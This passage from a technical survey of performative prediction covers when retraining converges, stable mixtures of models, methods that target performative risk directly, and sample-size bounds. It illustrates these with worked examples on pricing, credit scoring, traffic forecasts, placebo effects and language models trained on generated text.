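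They also showed that measuring sensitivity by the Wasserstein-1 distance would not be enough to guarantee convergence. In their counterexample, retraining alternates between two models forever, however small that sensitivity is.

The χ² condition excludes some standard examples. The divergence is infinite if deploying one model produces records that could not occur under another. This happens in the credit simulator, which treats a finite dataset as the whole population and shifts applicants' features to new values.

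Mofakhami and colleagues' example satisfies the condition. A platform rejects posts with a probability that rises with the model's score, and a rejected author submits a new post drawn at random from the base distribution. If every post is rejected with probability at least r, the convergence factor is (1 − r)/r, or twice that for neural networks, so the guarantee requires r to be above ½, or above ⅔ for neural networks. The platform must therefore reject most posts whatever the model predicts, which limits the model's influence. The theorem covers more kinds of model than the original, but it still requires weak feedback and guarantees only stability. As in the original theorem, the number of deployments grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

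### Data that the model only partly affects

*Partially Performative Prediction* studies the case where only a share 1 − α of each round's data depends on the deployed model, and the remaining share α comes from an outside source. Each refit multiplies the distance to that round's stable point by at most (1 − α)ρ, so the threshold for ε rises to γ/((1 − α)β). If half of a bank's applicants know nothing about its model, the threshold for feedback among the other half doubles. In the shifting average at ε = 1.2, retraining converges if more than a sixth of the records come from a fixed outside source.

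If the outside source changes, the stable point moves from round to round, while each refit aims at the stable point of the round just finished. The paper measures the effect by regret, which here means the total performative risk over all rounds minus the total risk of those rounds' stable points. Regret stays bounded if the stable points settle quickly enough, but can keep growing otherwise. In a credit-scoring simulation, a larger share of outside data reduced regret when the source was fixed but increased it when the source changed at random.

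As before, retraining needs one deployment per round, and the guarantee compares it only with stable points, which can have a high performative risk.

### Data that remember earlier models

The distribution map assumes that people respond only to the current model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let each round's data depend on the previous round's data as well, with sensitivity at most ε to each. They proved that retraining converges if ε is below 1 and

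ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β

When β and γ are equal, the limit on ε falls from 1 to ½. The limit is stricter because effects build up when a developer deploys a new model and keeps it. The data first move by up to ε per unit of change in the model. That shift moves the next round's data by up to a further ε², then ε³, and so on, for a total of up to ε/(1 − ε).

The same substitution gives 2L_zε/(γ(1 − ε)) as their bound on the distance from the stable point to the optimum, which is the model with the lowest risk once the data have fully responded to it. Retraining still needs one deployment per refit. If it converges, a small bound guarantees that the final model is close to this optimum, but the model may also be close when the bound is large.

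Brown and colleagues also give an example in which retraining fails to converge when ε is above ½. The outcome in each round is 1 plus ε times the last outcome plus ε times the current forecast. Retraining sets the forecast equal to the last outcome, so the two ε terms add up to 2ε times the last outcome, and each change in the forecast is 2ε times the one before.

Memory can also help retraining converge. In another of their models, a share s of the data reflects the response to the current model, and the rest keeps its previous distribution. In the shifting-average example, each refit then multiplies the error by 1 − s + sε instead of ε. At ε = −2, retraining diverges if everyone responds at once, because each error is twice as large as the last. If only half the data respond in each round, the multiplier is −0.5 and retraining converges. Memory does not help in this way when feedback is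 self-fulfilling. At ε = 0.9, setting s = 0.5 raises the multiplier to 0.95 and slows convergence, and above ε = 1 retraining diverges for any positive s.

### Randomising over past models

When feedback is strong, a single stable model may exist but be very hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved that finding it is PPAD-complete once ρ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, for which no fast general method is known.

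Farina and Perdomo (2026), who report that result in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by deploying a mixture of models. The developer draws a model at random from a fixed collection each time one is needed. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture causes. It is η-stable if no single model's average loss on that data would be lower by more than η.

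Their method comes from online learning, in which a learner chooses a model in each round and then observes a loss. The losses can arise in any way, so they may depend on the model just chosen. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round tends to zero. Farina and Perdomo ran such an algorithm on one record from each deployed model and proved that an equal mixture of the T models it produces is η-stable in expectation, where η is the regret divided by T.

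The proof has two steps. First, by the definition of regret, the average loss of the deployed models on the collected records exceeds that of any fixed model by at most the regret per round. Second, the same bound holds for expected losses, because the developer chooses each model before drawing its record, so the sampling error is zero on average. The proof never compares the data caused by two different models, so it needs no limit on ε and allows the data to change abruptly as the model changes.

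### Follow-the-leader

One no-regret algorithm closely resembles ordinary retraining. Follow-the-leader fits each new model to all the records collected so far, whereas RRM uses only the data from the latest model. If the loss is strongly convex and its slope never exceeds G, the resulting mixture is η-stable with

η = (G²/2γ) × (ln T + 1)/T

With G and γ both equal to 1, the developer needs about 340 deployments to bring η down to 0.01.

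In the step-function example, retraining on only the latest data gives forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, with a loss of 1 in every round. Follow-the-leader, which pools the data, starts from the same forecast of 1 and then gives 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on. Its forecasts approach ½ and its loss approaches the minimum of ¼. In this case the mixture becomes optimal as well as stable.

Retraining does not always lead to a good forecast. In the shifting average with ε = 1.2 and forecasts limited to between −10 and 10, retraining on the latest data reached the poor forecast of 10 after six refits. When the developer pooled equal-sized batches, starting with the base data, the forecast still reached 10 after about 160 rounds.

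This example also shows why a stable mixture need not beat one-off training. The forecast 10 causes a mean of 13. On that data its excess loss is 4.5, while the one-off forecast of 1 would have an excess loss of 72. But if the developer had deployed the forecast of 1, the mean would have been 2.2 and the excess loss only 0.72. Stability involves only the comparison on the data caused by the forecast 10, while performative risk measures each forecast's loss on the data it causes itself.

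The approach extends to other losses and settings:

- If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, gradient descent gives η = 1.5GW/√T, where W is the width of the permitted range. With G and W equal to 1, reaching η = 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments.
- Squared error and log loss are generally not strongly convex for each individual record unless the developer adds a penalty. For these losses, a method called online Newton step makes η shrink roughly as d ln T/T, where d is the number of parameters.
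- Several developers may influence the same data, as navigation apps do. Earlier theory required the squares of their individual ρ values to sum to less than 1, so four equally influential apps each needed ρ below ½. Farina and Perdomo need no such limit if every developer uses a no-regret algorithm.
- If the data depend on the whole history of models, the sequence of models is stable in hindsight: no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the same data.

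In the basic setting, the guarantee assumes that people respond to the model drawn for them rather than to the whole mixture. It also requires a no-regret algorithm, which is much harder to find without convexity. In a later paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least ¼. The results therefore don't automatically carry over to neural networks.

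### Stabilising with fewer deployments

That later paper reduces the number of deployments by collecting more data from each one. The method starts with a region containing all permitted models and repeatedly cuts parts of it away:

1. Choose a model well inside the remaining region, deploy it and collect a batch of data.
2. Use the average slope of the loss on that batch to find the direction in which the loss rises, and discard the part of the region on that side of the model.
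3. Repeat until the region is very small. Then calculate, without further deployments, how often the final mixture should use each deployed model.

For a convex loss with d parameters, this takes roughly d ln(1/η) deployments, whatever the strength or form of the feedback. Farina and Perdomo proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case when η is at most 1/d.

The cutting method needs far fewer deployments than follow-the-leader when the model is small and the required accuracy is high. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, it needs about 90 deployments for a model with 10 parameters and η = 0.0001, while follow-the-leader needs about 60,000 when G and γ equal 1. For a model with 1,000 parameters and η = 0.01, the cutting method needs more deployments, about 4,600 compared with about 340 for follow-the-leader.

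| Method | Limit on feedback | Approximate deployments | Data from each deployment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | ρ below 1 | ln(1/η)/(1 − ρ) | The whole distribution | One stable model |
| Follow-the-leader, strongly convex loss | None | ln(1/η)/η | One record | Stable mixture |
| Gradient descent, convex loss | None | 1/η² | One record | Stable mixture |
| Cutting method, convex loss | None | d ln(1/η) | About 1/η² records, or 1/η if strongly convex | Stable mixture |

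(For RRM, η is the distance from the stable model. For the other methods, it is the shortfall in loss.)

If ρ is at most 1 and the batches are large enough, the developer can replace the cutting method's mixture with a single model by averaging the mixture's parameters. Farina and Perdomo proved that this average model is itself η-stable, even at ρ = 1, where RRM can fail. The number of deployments needed does not grow as ρ approaches 1, whereas RRM slows down sharply.

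None of this ensures low performative risk. The cutting method measures the slope of the loss on the current data and, like ordinary retraining, doesn't account for how a different model would change that data.

### Which signals survive strong feedback

A platform that ranks videos may care more about the order of its predictions than their size. Hardt proved a convergence result for ranking that holds for any strength of positive feedback. As in the earlier example, the average outcome is a stable signal, such as video quality, plus a multiple of the deployed prediction.

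After each refit, the platform rescales its predictions to a fixed overall size, so feedback cannot inflate them without limit. Each refit also adds the stable signal again. If the signal has strength a and the feedback has strength ε, each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal by at most ε/(a + ε). The predictions therefore converge to a multiple of the signal, unless they start exactly opposite to it.

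Strong feedback slows convergence. Suppose the predictions start at a right angle to the signal, which means they are uncorrelated with quality if both average zero. The bound guarantees an angle below 10 degrees after 24 deployments if feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, and after 243 if it is 99 times as strong.

The result assumes unlimited data and equally strong feedback for every item. When the strength varies, retraining can converge to the wrong ranking. Hardt's formula for retraining with a penalty λ gives a final prediction of q/(1 + λ − ε) for a video with quality q and feedback strength ε. With λ = 1, a video with quality 1 and feedback strength 0.5 ends with a prediction of 0.67. A worse video, with quality 0.9 and feedback strength 1, ends with a prediction of 0.9 and ranks higher.

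Under its assumptions, Hardt's theorem guarantees that the predictions are in the right order, but not that performative risk is low. Rescaling holds the predictions at a fixed size, so they can be far from the outcomes they cause.

### Language models trained on their own output

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. The stable signal is the distribution of words in real text. Suppose a share w of each round's training text comes from the latest model and the rest is real. With unlimited data and an exact fit, each round multiplies the gap between the model's word probabilities and those of real text by w. Even if 90% of the text is generated, the gap falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds.

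The model still converges to real text if the share of real text shrinks slowly enough, for example from ½ to ⅓ to ¼ and so on. If the share instead shrinks from ¼ to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains forever. With no real text, the model never changes.

Keeping old training data makes convergence much slower. If a developer adds fixed amounts of real and generated text to a growing pool each round, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−p), where p is the fraction of the added text that is real. When p is 10%, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

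These theorems are about an idealised model with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Hardt cites earlier work in which repeated training on generated text made models degenerate, for instance by losing part of the range of real text, and the theorems can't rule this out. The feedback is also weak by the standard of the original threshold, because w plays the role of ε and stays below 1 whenever there is some real text.

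Here too, retraining can converge to a model that does not have the lowest performative risk. Suppose real text continues a sentence with either of two words equally often, and 90% of the training text is generated. The stable model gives each word a probability of 50%, and its expected log loss on the mixed text is 0.69. A model that gives one word a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.41, because it makes most of the text more predictable. For a developer who wants to imitate real text, the stable model is better despite its higher performative risk.

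## Theorems on training for the data a model will cause

A stable model can still have a high performative risk, so performative risk minimisation (PRM) targets that risk directly. The theorems in this section concern when a developer can find the performative optimum, and how much data and knowledge of the model's effect on its data this takes.

### The part of the gradient that retraining ignores

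Let R(θ, φ) be the expected loss of model θ on the data that model φ causes. Performative risk is R(θ, θ). Miller and colleagues write its gradient (its slope in each parameter) as the sum of a loss term and a shift term:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇loss(Z; θ)] + E[loss(Z; θ) ∇log p_θ(Z)]

The averages are over records Z drawn from D(θ), the gradients are with respect to θ, and p_θ is the probability density of D(θ). Retraining uses only the loss term, which is the slope the risk would have if the data distribution did not change with θ. The shift term is positive if a higher θ makes high-loss records more common.

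In the shifting average with b = 1, let g = 1 + εθ − θ be the gap between the mean outcome and the forecast. The total slope of the loss is the sum of the loss term, −g, and the shift term, εg. At ε = 1.2 and θ = 1, the gap is 1.2, so the loss term is −1.2 and the shift term is 1.44. Raising the forecast would reduce the loss on the current data, but the total slope is +0.24, so the loss increases once the shift in the data is included. Retraining still raises the forecast. When ε is between 0 and 1, retraining works because the shift term is smaller in magnitude than the loss term and cannot reverse the sign of the slope.

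*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who sets prices from current sales. If the seller ignores the shift term, a higher price always looks more profitable, because the calculation leaves out the customers that the higher price would drive away.

A developer can estimate the loss term from current data alone, but estimating the shift term requires some knowledge of how the data respond to the model. The formula above uses the density p_θ, which developers rarely have. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024) derive an alternative in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* that requires knowing only how deployment changes the records. If deploying θ adds Mθ to every record, where M is a fixed matrix, the shift term is the transpose of M times the average slope of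 the loss with respect to the record.

The shift-based estimate is also less noisy. When a forecast of ten normally distributed quantities matches the means it causes, the density-based estimate has 42 times the variance of the shift-based one, or 6 times after the best standard correction. The density-based estimate gets worse as the forecast moves away from the means it causes, which can happen when feedback is strong.

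### When performative risk is convex

A function is convex if it curves upward everywhere, like a bowl. Any local minimum is then a global one, so a developer who keeps moving downhill will reach the optimum. Performative risk can be non-convex even when the loss is convex.

Miller and colleagues proved that performative risk has curvature of at least γ − 2εβ under the usual assumptions (strong convexity γ, smoothness β and sensitivity ε) plus a condition called mixture dominance. Performative risk is therefore convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), which is half the threshold below which retraining provably converges.

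The one-parameter case shows where the factor of two comes from. The curvature of R(θ, θ) has three parts:

- the curvature of the loss on fixed data, which is at least γ;
- twice the interaction, which is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the data shift, and which is at least −εβ;
- the curvature from the shift, which describes how a fixed model's loss bends as the deployed model changes, and which mixture dominance keeps at or above zero.

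The interaction between the model and the data counts twice because a change in θ changes both, and each change alters the effect of the other. Retraining changes them one at a time. Each refit multiplies small errors by the negative of the ratio of the interaction to the curvature of the loss, so convergence requires only that εβ < γ.

Applying this to the examples solved earlier gives:

| Example | Loss curvature | Interaction | Shift curvature | Curvature of performative risk | Error multiplier in retraining |
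|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting average | 1 | −ε | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε |
| Biased coin | 2 | −2ε | 0 | 2 − 4ε | ε |
| Spread only | 1 | 0 | ε² | 1 + ε² | 0 |
| Shop | 1 | −ε | 0 | 1 − 2ε | ε |

The biased coin and the shop stop being convex at ε = ½, which equals γ/(2β) in both cases, while the shifting average and the spread example stay convex for every ε. Shift curvature doesn't affect the last column, so retraining can follow the same path in two problems whose optima are far apart, as it does in the shifting average and the shop.

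Above the threshold, PRM can get stuck at a local minimum. In the shop at ε = 0.75, the risk is −0.25θ². If θ can range from −1 to 2, a downhill search from −0.5 ends at −1, where the risk is −0.25, even though the optimum is at 2, where the risk is −1.

### What mixture dominance means

Mixture dominance compares the data caused by deploying the model halfway between any two models with an equal mix of the data those two cause. It requires any fixed model's expected loss to be no higher on the halfway model's data than on the mix. The same must hold for every other point between the two models, with the mix weighted accordingly.

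The condition holds for any loss if the outcome is yes or no and its probability is linear in θ, because the halfway model's data then match the mix exactly. It can fail when the response to the model levels off. For example, if fraud rises quickly as a bank starts to loosen its rules and then flattens out, halfway rules will attract more fraud than the average of the amounts under strict and loose rules.

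Miller and colleagues also proved that mixture dominance holds for location-scale families if the loss is convex in the data. In these families, deploying θ shifts every record, stretches the data around their average, or both, by amounts linear in θ. Suppose one model moves a record to 0, another moves it to 2, and the loss is the record's square. The model halfway between them moves the record to 1, for a loss of 1, while an equal mix of the two models' data has an average loss of 2.

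### Why some strong effects keep the risk convex

For location-scale families, the threshold γ/(2β) can be too pessimistic. If the loss also curves upward in the data, by at least γ_z, then moving the data adds shift curvature. When a unit change in θ moves the data by an amount m, the interaction is at least −βm and the shift curvature is at least γ_z m². The total is therefore at least

γ − 2βm + γ_z m²

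The negative term grows in proportion to m and the last term grows with m², so if a moderate effect removes convexity, a strong enough one restores it. The expression is lowest at m = β/γ_z, where it equals γ − β²/γ_z. If this value is zero or more, performative risk is convex at every strength. In the shifting average, all three constants are 1, so the lowest value is zero.

Miller and colleagues give the example of an election forecast. A large predicted margin discourages people from voting, which changes the actual margin by an amount linear in θ. The forecast is also linear in θ, so the error is too. The expected squared or absolute error is therefore convex in θ, however strongly voters react.

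This stronger result does not apply to the credit simulator, although its applicants' features form a location family. The simulator's logistic loss has no positive minimum curvature in the features, so γ_z is zero and the theorem guarantees convexity only up to γ/(2β).

Convexity makes the optimum easier to find but does not bring the stable point closer to it. When the model changes only the spread of the data, performative risk is convex however strong the model's influence is, yet retraining removes none of the loss that the feedback adds.

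### Learning the effect, then optimising

A developer can reach the optimum with far less data by first estimating how the data respond. Miller and colleagues analyse a two-stage method for location families, in which deploying θ changes a base record z₀ to z₀ + Mθ and the matrix M is unknown:

1. Deploy n random models and collect one record from each.
2. Estimate M by least squares, which finds the matrix that best predicts the records from the models' parameters.
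3. Deploy the model θ = 0, which leaves the data undisturbed, and collect n base records.
4. For any candidate θ, add the estimate of Mθ to each base record. This simulates the data that θ would cause.
5. Choose the θ with the lowest average loss on its own simulated data.

Steps 4 and 5 need no new deployments. To come within Δ of the lowest performative risk, the two-stage method needs on the order of d/Δ records, where d is the number of parameters and each record has a similar number of entries. Derivative-free search deploys slightly altered models and infers the slope only from the differences in their losses. It needs on the order of d²/Δ² records. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with 10 parameters and Δ = 0.01, the two-stage method needs about 1,000 records and derivative-free search about a million. With 100 parameters and the same Δ, they need about 10,000 and 100 million.

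The theorem requires performative risk to be strongly convex and the effect to be a pure shift. Its constants also depend on the strength of the effect, and one error term in the proof grows with the sixth power of the size of M. This is an upper bound, so the method may do much better, but the theorem's guarantee is weaker when feedback is strong.

Step 1 uses a new deployment for every record, which would be impractical for many developers. If each deployment supplied a large batch of records instead, about d sufficiently different models would be enough to identify M. Those models are random, however, and their predictions would affect people while the data is being collected.

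### Using the wrong formula

The two-stage method assumes that the developer knows the form of the effect, a caveat that Kehrenberg and colleagues also raise. Lin and Zrnic proved a bound that allows for a wrong form. The fitted model's performative risk exceeds the optimum's by at most

2 × (misspecification error + sampling error)

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all permitted models, between the true performative risk and the risk under the best-fitting formula.

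Another of their coin examples has a curved effect, which the developer approximates with a straight line. For illustration, suppose a forecast θ between 0 and 1 makes the true probability of heads 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ². The developer deploys forecasts spread evenly over the range and fits the formula 0.5 + kθ. With unlimited data, the best fit is k = 0.25. The loss is squared error:

| Method | Forecast | Probability of heads | Performative risk |
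|---|---|---|---|
| One-off training | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.250 |
| Retraining to convergence | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.228 |
| PRM with the straight-line formula | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.219 |
| Performative optimum | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

The wrong formula still beats retraining here, with an excess risk of 0.019 compared with 0.028. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee this, because its bound on the excess risk is 0.10 when the misspecification error is 0.05.

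The bound is more useful when the formula is right for most people. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the formula is correct for all but a share p of the population, who may behave arbitrarily, misspecification adds at most 4p to the risk. When p is 5%, this limit is 0.20, which is useful only where feedback adds more than that to the risk.

### Search without a formula for the response

Some newer methods estimate the shift term by experiment during training. Hamaguchi and colleagues assume that the developer knows the type of distribution but not how it depends on the model. For example, daily sales might follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts, with a rate that depends on the price in an unknown way. At each step, the developer deploys the current model and then, for each parameter, one version with that parameter slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. The change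 in the estimated rates gives the shift term.

Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, drop the assumption about the type of distribution as well. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Deploy the current model and use its data to compute the loss that nearby models would have if the data stayed still.
2. Deploy one slightly altered model per parameter to estimate the shift term.
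3. Combine the two estimates, choose the best model within a small region around the current one, and deploy it.
4. Keep the new model if the risk falls by about as much as predicted. Otherwise, return to the old model and shrink the region.

The method makes better use of data than ordinary derivative-free search because it treats the loss as known. But each step still takes d + 2 deployments, and the total data needed grows with d³ and with the inverse sixth power of the tolerance for the remaining slope. Halving the tolerance multiplies the data by 64. For Hamaguchi and colleagues' method, the factor is 32 when the data are normally distributed with a fixed variance. Du and colleagues also found in experiments that methods with a formula for the response can need less data when the formula is accurate.

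Both guarantees concern only points where the slope of performative risk is close to zero. Such a point may be a local minimum rather than the global optimum. In the shop at ε = 0.75, the slope is also zero at the stable point, where the risk is highest.

No method can avoid this limitation in general unless some computational problems widely believed to be hard turn out to be easy. Finding the global optimum is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even a local optimum can be PLS-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a class of local search problems with no known fast algorithm.

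### PERM: one sample and a known effect

Performative empirical risk minimisation (PERM) needs only a base sample, because the developer already knows how the model will affect the data. Kirev and colleagues derive PERM for the case where predictions change labels.

Labels and predictions are each 1 or −1. Let η be the probability that a record with given features has label 1 before deployment. After the model makes a prediction h, this probability becomes

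- a₁η + a₂ if h = 1
- a₃η + a₄ if h = −1

The numbers a₁ to a₄ set the strength and direction of the effect. With no effect, a₁ = a₃ = 1 and a₂ = a₄ = 0. The features do not change.

A prediction of 1 is wrong with probability 1 − a₁η − a₂, and a prediction of −1 is wrong with probability a₃η + a₄. The developer does not know η, but because both expressions are linear in η, PERM can replace it with 1 for each record labeled 1 and with 0 for each record labeled −1, and the average will still be right. This would fail if the new probability were η², for instance, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average would give η instead.

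For a label Y, the replacement for η is (1 + Y)/2. Similarly, (1 + h)/2 equals 1 when the prediction is 1 and 0 otherwise, and (1 − h)/2 does the opposite. The estimated error for a record is then

(1 + h)/2 × [1 − a₂ − a₁(1 + Y)/2] + (1 − h)/2 × [a₄ + a₃(1 + Y)/2]

Multiplying out gives α₁h + α₂Y + α₃Yh + α₄, where

- α₁ = (2 − a₁ − 2a₂ − a₃ − 2a₄)/4
- α₂ = (a₃ − a₁)/4
- α₃ = −(a₁ + a₃)/4
- α₄ = (2 − a₁ − 2a₂ + a₃ + 2a₄)/4

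The average of this expression over the sample is the performative empirical risk, and PERM chooses the classifier that minimises it. When the model has no effect on its data, the expression is ½ − ½Yh, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error, so PERM is the same as one-off training.

### When PERM and one-off training choose differently

Suppose the classifier is flexible enough to make the best prediction for each record. PERM predicts 1 when this gives the lower chance of error, that is, when 1 − a₁η − a₂ is less than a₃η + a₄. If a₁ + a₃ is positive, this means predicting 1 when

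η > (1 − a₂ − a₄)/(a₁ + a₃)

One-off training (ERM) predicts 1 when η exceeds ½. The methods disagree only about records whose η lies between the two cut-offs.

The cut-offs coincide when α₁ = 0. The classifier then affects the performative empirical risk only through α₃Yh. Since α₃ is negative when a₁ + a₃ is positive, PERM picks the classifier that agrees with the base labels most often, as ERM does. This holds for any set of classifiers and any sample, however strong the effect.

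Kirev and colleagues' traffic example can meet this condition. A prediction of 1, meaning heavy traffic, multiplies the probability of heavy traffic by a, because drivers avoid the road. A prediction of light traffic changes that probability from η to (1 − b)η + b, because more drivers take the road. So a₁ = a, a₂ = 0, a₃ = 1 − b and a₄ = b, which gives α₁ = (1 − a − b)/4. This is zero when a + b = 1, which means the two predictions have equally strong effects.

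When a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the self-negating effect is very strong. On a road with a 70% chance of heavy traffic, ERM and PERM both predict heavy traffic, which reduces the chance to 14%, so the prediction is wrong 86% of the time. A prediction of light traffic would be wrong 94% of the time. Feedback raises the error from 30% to 86%, but PERM cannot improve on one-off training because the only other prediction is worse.

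Retraining does worse because its predictions keep alternating. After a prediction of heavy traffic, the chance of heavy traffic in the new data is 14%, so the retrained model predicts light traffic. The chance then rises to 94%, and the next retrained model predicts heavy traffic. The error alternates between 86% and 94%. With the weaker effect a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the predictions alternate only for roads with a base probability between 37.5% and 62.5%. For all other roads, the three methods agree.

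The placebo example is self-fulfilling and gives a different ranking. A prediction of 1 means a patient's disease will progress, and the stress of hearing this raises the probability of progression from η to (1 − a)η + a. A prediction of remission has no effect. PERM's cut-off for η is therefore (1 − a)/(2 − a).

At a = 0.5 the cut-off is ⅓. For a patient with η = 0.4, ERM predicts remission and is wrong with probability 0.4. PERM predicts progression, which raises the probability of progression from 0.4 to 0.7, so it is wrong with probability 0.3. PERM is more accurate for this patient, but its prediction makes the patient more likely to get worse.

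Retraining never corrects ERM's choice in this example. After a prediction of remission, the probability of progression is still 0.4, so the refit predicts remission again. Patients with η above ½ are told that their disease will progress, which makes progression more likely, so the refit repeats that prediction too. Both groups' predictions are stable at every strength.

If η is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across patients, the average errors are:

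| Strength a | PERM's cut-off | Error, one-off training and retraining | Error, PERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.238 | 0.237 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.188 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.138 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |

PERM's advantage over ERM is a²/(8(2 − a)), which is negligible when feedback is weak and grows quickly as feedback strengthens. The advantage also grew with feedback strength in simulations by Kirev and colleagues.

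### PERM's guarantee

Kirev and colleagues proved that PERM can learn from a finite sample whenever ordinary learning is possible with the same set of classifiers. For a choice among N classifiers and a sample of n records, PERM's performative risk exceeds the lowest available by at most

2(|α₁| + |α₂| + |α₃|) × √(2(ln 2N + ln(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For infinite sets of classifiers, they replace ln N with a measure of how well the set can fit random labels.

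Stronger feedback doesn't always make learning harder. With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.046 without feedback, 0.058 in the placebo example at a = 0.5, and 0.009 in the traffic example at a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. In the traffic example, every classifier is wrong at least 80% of the time, so the classifier has little influence on the error and the bound is low.

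PERM can also handle effects on features. The developer weights each base record by how much more or less common it becomes after deployment. The weight must be known, depend on the model only through its prediction for that record, and never exceed some limit K. The error bound grows in proportion to K, so an effect that doubles K requires four times as much data for the same guarantee. The method fails if deployment produces records that never occur in the base data, because reweighting cannot add them.

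### The price of not knowing the effect

Developers may know a₁ to a₄ only approximately. Suppose each number lies in a known interval, and let u be the total length of the four intervals. Kirev and colleagues proved that if PERM uses the midpoints, the uncertainty adds at most u to its excess risk. They also proved that for any learning method that sees only base data, there is a case in which the excess risk is at least u/4 with probability at least ½.

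To see why, suppose that all records have the same features and half have label 1. Only a₁ is uncertain, and its interval has length u. A prediction of 1 is wrong with probability 1 − a₂ − a₁/2. Suppose also that the other numbers make both predictions equally good when a₁ is at its midpoint. Predicting 1 then has an error u/4 lower than the other prediction if a₁ is at the top of its interval, and u/4 higher if it is at the bottom. The base data are the same either way, so even an unlimited sample can't show which prediction is better. With u = 0.2, no sample can rule out an excess risk of 0.05.

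When a model's effect on its data is uncertain, retraining and the two-stage method have an advantage over PERM because they use data collected after a deployment, which could show what the effect is.

A wrong estimate can also make PERM worse than one-off training (ERM). In the placebo example with evenly spread patients, suppose the developer assumes a strength of a = 0.5 and uses a cut-off of ⅓. If the true strength is 0.5, this cut-off lowers the average error by 0.021 compared with ERM. If there is no placebo effect, it raises the error by 0.028. PERM with this assumption beats ERM only if the true strength is above 2/7 (about 0.29).

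### Limiting the direction of the effect instead of its strength

The threshold γ/(2β) applies equally to all effects of the same size, whatever their direction. Cyffers and colleagues (2024) show that direction can matter more than size, starting with a pricing model.

Suppose a product with price θ has demand z = 100 − 10θ. A seller maximising revenue has the loss −zθ. This loss has no curvature on fixed data, so γ is zero and the usual theorems do not apply. But the interaction is positive, because a higher price lowers demand, which reduces the gain from raising the price further. Performative risk therefore has a curvature of 2 × 10 = 20. It would be convex however slowly demand fell with price, but not if demand rose with price.

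Suppose the seller can charge at most 8. One-off training assumes demand stays at 100, so it sets the price to 8. Demand then falls to 20, and revenue is 160. Retraining keeps the price at 8, because at any fixed positive demand a higher price brings in more. The optimal price is 5, with revenue of 250. If each unit of price drove away 12 customers instead of 10, revenue would be 32 under both methods and 208 at the optimum. If it drove away 6.25 or fewer, the best permitted price would be 8, and both methods would find it.

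Cyffers and colleagues extend the idea to classification with a favoured class, such as applicants who will repay a loan. The classifier gives features x a score equal to the weighted sum xᵀθ, and a high score predicts the favoured class. Members of the other class change their features from u to u + Mθ to raise their scores. Their new score is

uᵀθ + θᵀMθ

Performative risk is convex if M is positive semidefinite, meaning that θᵀMθ is never negative. Under this condition, the response never lowers the scores of people in the unfavoured class, so it makes them harder to tell apart from the favoured class. The size of M does not matter. The loss on the unfavoured class is convex in their score and never falls as the score rises. Because θᵀMθ is convex in θ, this loss is also convex in θ. The favoured class does not move, so its loss is convex as usual.

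This argument covers logistic, hinge and exponential loss, which are all standard for classification. The paper also states the result for squared error, but it can fail for that loss. For example, with one feature, M = 1, and two equally common classes with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for the favoured class and −4 for the other, the curvature of performative risk at θ = 2 is −4.

The theorem does not cover the credit simulator of Perdomo and colleagues, because applicants of both classes in that simulator shift their features in the same direction. The result still holds when the favoured class moves too, but only if its movement also makes classification harder.

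### The link to adversarial robustness

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for an opponent who alters each input, within some limit, to maximise loss. Cyffers and colleagues proved that minimising performative risk in their setting is a problem of this kind if M is symmetric and θᵀMθ is positive for every nonzero θ. The opponent can alter only the unfavoured class. If M moves each feature by s times its weight, the opponent can move each record in that class by up to s‖θ‖. The most damaging move within that limit is sθ, the same move people make in response to the model.

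The opponent's limit grows with the classifier's weights, so large weights are costly. If the classes are equally common, the size of the optimal weights satisfies

‖θ‖ ≤ (distance between the class means)/s

For class means 2 apart, the limit is 2 at s = 1 and 0.2 at s = 10. This may help explain why retraining often does well in experiments when the developer adds a penalty on large weights, because the penalty also shrinks the weights, without a model of the feedback. The two are not equivalent, because the effect acts inside the loss on one class, while an ordinary penalty is a separate term that ignores the classes.

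They also differ in which weights they shrink. If applicants can change only some features, the opponent can alter only those. The optimal classifier can then still rely on the fixed features under strong feedback, while an ordinary penalty shrinks the weights on both kinds of feature.

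## Results on learning from limited samples

Most of the theorems so far assume that the developer sees the whole distribution each model causes. A real developer sees only n records in each round, so every refit contains sampling error. Because each deployed model shifts the data, part of that error carries over into the next refit. One-off training incurs sampling error only once, so retraining does better only if correcting for feedback reduces the error by more than the extra sampling noise increases it.

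### The original finite-sample theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that RERM works with high probability if ε is below γ/(2β), half the threshold for RRM, and the developer collects enough fresh records in each round. The models do not converge to the stable point itself. They come within a chosen distance δ of it after about

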